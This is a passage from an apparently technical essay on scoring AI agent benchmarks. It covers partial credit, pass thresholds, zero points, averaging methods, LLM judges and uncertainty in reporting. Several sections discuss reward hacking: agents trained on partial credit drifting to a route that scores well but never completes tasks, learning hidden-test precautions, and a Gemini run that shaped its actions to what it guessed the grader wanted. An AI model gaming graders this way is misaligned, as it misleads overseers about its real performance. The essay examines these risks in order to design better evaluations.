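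The table gives the number of tiers, with $S$ in brackets. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests with open-ended scores, SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune measure how much an agent speeds up code, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions. The METR row covers tasks from that organisation's studies of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
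|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| METR | 3.7% | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | – |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |

Ordinary partial credit added a tier on one benchmark, removed one on another and left the other three unchanged. On ALE-Bench, five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so partial credit gives them all the maximum on almost every task and can't separate them. Pass/fail scoring plus credit for the margin above the reference restored all three tiers. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scoring already separated the models, the finer scores mostly added noise from a few extreme competition results.

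These findings fit with Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where few runs get near the reference solution. ALE-Bench was once in a similar position. Among 46 models released by the end of 2025, the top ten formed one tier under pass/fail scoring and two with partial credit up to the reference. Among the 95 later models, the top ten formed one tier under both. Partial credit below the reference helped until the leading models outgrew it. (With only 40 tasks, Dong and colleagues caution that tier counts above two depend on the calibration.)

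Raising the pass mark has the opposite weakness, in that it can hide differences between weaker models. When Dong and colleagues required agents to match the contest winner instead of the median human, the later top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem.

The method of averaging can matter as much as the scores. SWE-fficiency's official score uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low results a large influence, and it put all seven models in one tier. Simple pass/fail scoring of the same runs gave four tiers. To illustrate the influence of low results, suppose one agent makes two programs four times faster and slows another to a tenth of its original speed, while a second agent changes nothing. The first agent's harmonic mean speedup is about 0.29, which is lower than the second agent's 1.

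| Way of averaging the three speeds | Two large gains, one large loss | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.7 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1.17 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.29 | 1 |

The first agent wins under two of the averages but loses badly under the harmonic mean, which very low results can dominate. Ordinary means are instead vulnerable to a few very high results. When Dong and colleagues summed ALE-Bench scores on a linear scale, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total. On a logarithmic scale, the same share of tasks accounted for 11%.

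A finer score can't make up for a poor verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches, while the scores of agents ranked next to each other near the top typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

### Choosing the weights

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue for partial credit on long tasks because an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is better than an agent that completes only one, even though both fail the task. They give the weights for one task, in which an agent must fix a program that queries its database too often. Finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the queries earns 0.35, keeping the data intact earns 0.20, and passing the supplied tests earns the remaining 0.20.

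With these weights, an agent that finds the cause and leaves the data alone scores 0.45. An agent that finds the cause and writes a fix that reduces the queries but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60. The second result is worse for the program's owner, and equal weights of 0.25 would only produce a tie. An agent that does nothing can also earn 0.20, if the check for intact data only compares the data before and after.

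Bank-World's mandatory requirements guard against this kind of failure. In Rupawalla's audit, 41 attempts included a payment without matching approval, and all 41 scored zero. But an attempt that misses a smaller requirement can still earn high partial credit without passing. In seven of eight attempts at an equipment-financing task, Gemini overwrote an existing review note that it should have kept. Its mean reward on the task was 0.939, but only one attempt fully passed. Whether 0.939 is too high depends on how much the bank needs that note.

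### Choosing the pass mark

A benchmark with partial credit needs a pass mark before it can report a pass rate. The counts from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench show how much the choice matters:

| Score required for a pass | Runs that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |

Lowering the success threshold from 1.00 to 0.85 makes the measured success rate almost five times as high for the same runs. A threshold slightly below 1 is sensible when a subtask measures closeness to a numerical target, since a tiny difference may not matter. It is harder to defend when the missing 0.05 comes from a failed test on valid input. Researchers should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because with this many runs scoring just below 0.95, a small change could favour a particular model.

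### Choosing the zero point

A score of 0.1 means little until the reader knows what scores 0. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories. They then ran the modified code to produce a model and measured the result. The ten tasks use different metrics, so the researchers converted them all to one scale, on which 0 is a model with no information about the task, 0.1 is the result of the repository's original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible value. For a submission that beats the original, the score is

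$$\sigma(x) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*) - \varphi(x_b)}$$

where $x$ is the submission's result, $x_b$ is the original algorithm's result, $x^*$ is the best possible one, and $\varphi$ is a function that puts the metric on a suitable scale.

An agent that submits the repository unchanged would score about 0.1. The average over all 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 of the attempts scored below 0.1. Four of the 29 combinations of model and settings averaged less than 0.1 over the ten tasks, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. Placing zero below the original algorithm's performance is useful because a slightly harmful change still scores higher than one that ruins the model. However, a reader who takes zero to mean "no improvement" will read the small positive scores as progress.

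The choice of $\varphi$ also affects measured progress. One task measures perplexity, which is lower for better text predictions and equals 1 when every prediction is perfect. A submission that reduced it from 53.4 to 16.2 covered 71% of the distance to 1. On a logarithmic scale, which matches how other tasks in the benchmark measure prediction, it covered 30% and scored 0.37. Part of the upper end of the scale is also unreachable, because ordinary text isn't fully predictable and no model can reach a perplexity of 1 on it.

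Dong and colleagues put zero somewhere else, at a baseline that takes little or no skill, such as leaving a program at its original speed. For a valid result, their proposed score is

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

where $J$ is the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. If an expert made a program four times faster, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that makes it sixteen times faster scores 2. An agent that changes nothing scores 0. The limit of 3 keeps a badly chosen reference from taking over the average. On SWE-fficiency, one expert's improvement was only 0.1%, and without the limit that single task would have supplied a third of the total score.

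### Choosing the judge

When a language model awards some of the credit, the ranking can depend on which model is the judge. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean reward in Bank-World's tasks with a simulated manager, 0.538 against Gemini's 0.510. When Opus judged the same attempts, Gemini led, 0.571 to 0.566. A bias toward its own work can't explain the change, because Opus's scores put Gemini first.

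The judges agreed on 96.4% of individual criteria and 98.6% of full passes, and Opus had the highest pass rate under both. The mean reward may be more sensitive than the pass rate because a verdict on one mandatory requirement can move an attempt from 0 to about 0.9 without making it a full pass. A lead of 0.005 is far smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so Rupawalla treats the comparison as inconclusive under either judge.

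### Training on the reported score

Chi and colleagues suggest that a benchmark like theirs would also make a good training environment, because a pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish between the many submissions that fail to beat the original algorithm. That is a good reason to train on partial credit, but training on the partial-credit score makes it less trustworthy as evidence of performance afterwards.

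Before an agent is trained on partial credit, its score can be a fair indicator of completion, since it earns most of the credit by trying to finish the task. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. Suppose an agent completes 40% of exchanges and averages 0.70 in partial credit. Training on partial credit could move it to the safe route described earlier, which scores 0.80 and never completes an exchange. If a report gave only the score, this drop in completion from 40% to zero would look like an improvement.

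Testing the agent on new customers would show whether it had memorised particular orders, but it wouldn't solve this problem. The same rule scores the new exchanges, so the safe route still earns 0.80.

Hidden tests also lose some of their value if a developer trains a model on their rewards, because the model could gradually learn which precautions raise the score. In one run of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent can't see that the grader will rename fields or add noise. Partial credit would speed up this learning because the score would rise for each precaution separately, just as a combination lock is easier to open with feedback on each digit.

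Rupawalla reports a small example of an agent trying to satisfy a grader without being told how it worked. In a development run, Gemini considered giving a customer a single $204 credit, then reasoned that the evaluator must want to see two deposits and split the amount. The customer would have received the right total either way, so the split did no harm. But Rupawalla warns that scores influence what developers train models to do, and that a grader that rewards unauthorised payments could teach agents to make them. Neither Bank-World nor AI4AI-Bench trained an agent on its own score, so the size of this effect on either benchmark is unknown.

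The simplest protection is to report a measure that training didn't use. T1's developers partly did this by training the terminal agent on the number of passed checks and reporting the share of tasks fully resolved, but both numbers came from the same checks. If those checks miss a requirement, such as the customer's confirmation in τ-bench, training can teach the agent to ignore it without lowering either number. A separate verifier, or a person who reviews a sample of episodes, is more likely to detect this.

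### What to report

A report should give the mean partial credit and the pass rate for the same runs, along with the weights, the pass mark and what zero means. If it also gives the number of attempts with zero, partial and full reward, as Bank-World does, readers can see whether a high mean comes from completed tasks or near misses. The high-progress failure rate described earlier is useful for the same reason.

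Both measures need an estimate of uncertainty that accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. Opus passed 88 of its 200 attempts on the tasks with a simulated manager, or 44%. If those were 200 independent trials, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 51%. But they were eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, and an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Rupawalla therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping the eight attempts at each one together, and got an interval from 30.5% to 57.5%, about twice as wide. Running more attempts on the same tasks would narrow the interval only a little, and adding new tasks would narrow it more.

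Repeated attempts also show how consistently a model passes each task, which an average score does not. On the same 25 tasks, Grok 4.7 passed 22 at least once but none on all eight attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 14 at least once, but it passed five of them on all eight. A bank that needs dependable results on those five tasks would prefer Sol, even if Grok's mean score were higher.

Finally, the report should include the scores of an agent that does nothing and an agent that only tries to collect easy credit. Rupawalla checked the grading rules and found that an agent that takes no action would score zero on 45 of the 50 tasks. On the other five, the rules only guarantee a score below a limit of 0.67 to 0.90, depending on the task, because a judge might accept some criteria by default. Rupawalla didn't run the judge on these cases. Inaction would average at most 0.15 over the 25 tasks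 with a simulated manager, well below the lowest-scoring model's 0.426.

An agent that only exploits the scoring rule needs more thought, because the evaluator has to look for loopholes. It might write empty files in the required format, copy the public examples or repeat whichever action pays. In the exchange environment, a short script could read the customer's email address, open the latest order and stop. If that is usually the right order, the script earns about 0.4 without understanding the request. The figures below are invented, but they show how such a comparison changes the reading of a score:

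| Agent | Mean partial credit (95% interval) | Exchanges completed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Script that opens the latest order | 0.40 | 0% |
| Language model | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) | 45% (33–57%) |

The model's score of 0.70 is halfway between the script's 0.40 and a perfect score. Using the script as the baseline therefore gives 50%, which is much closer to the model's 45% completion rate than the 70% obtained by measuring from zero.
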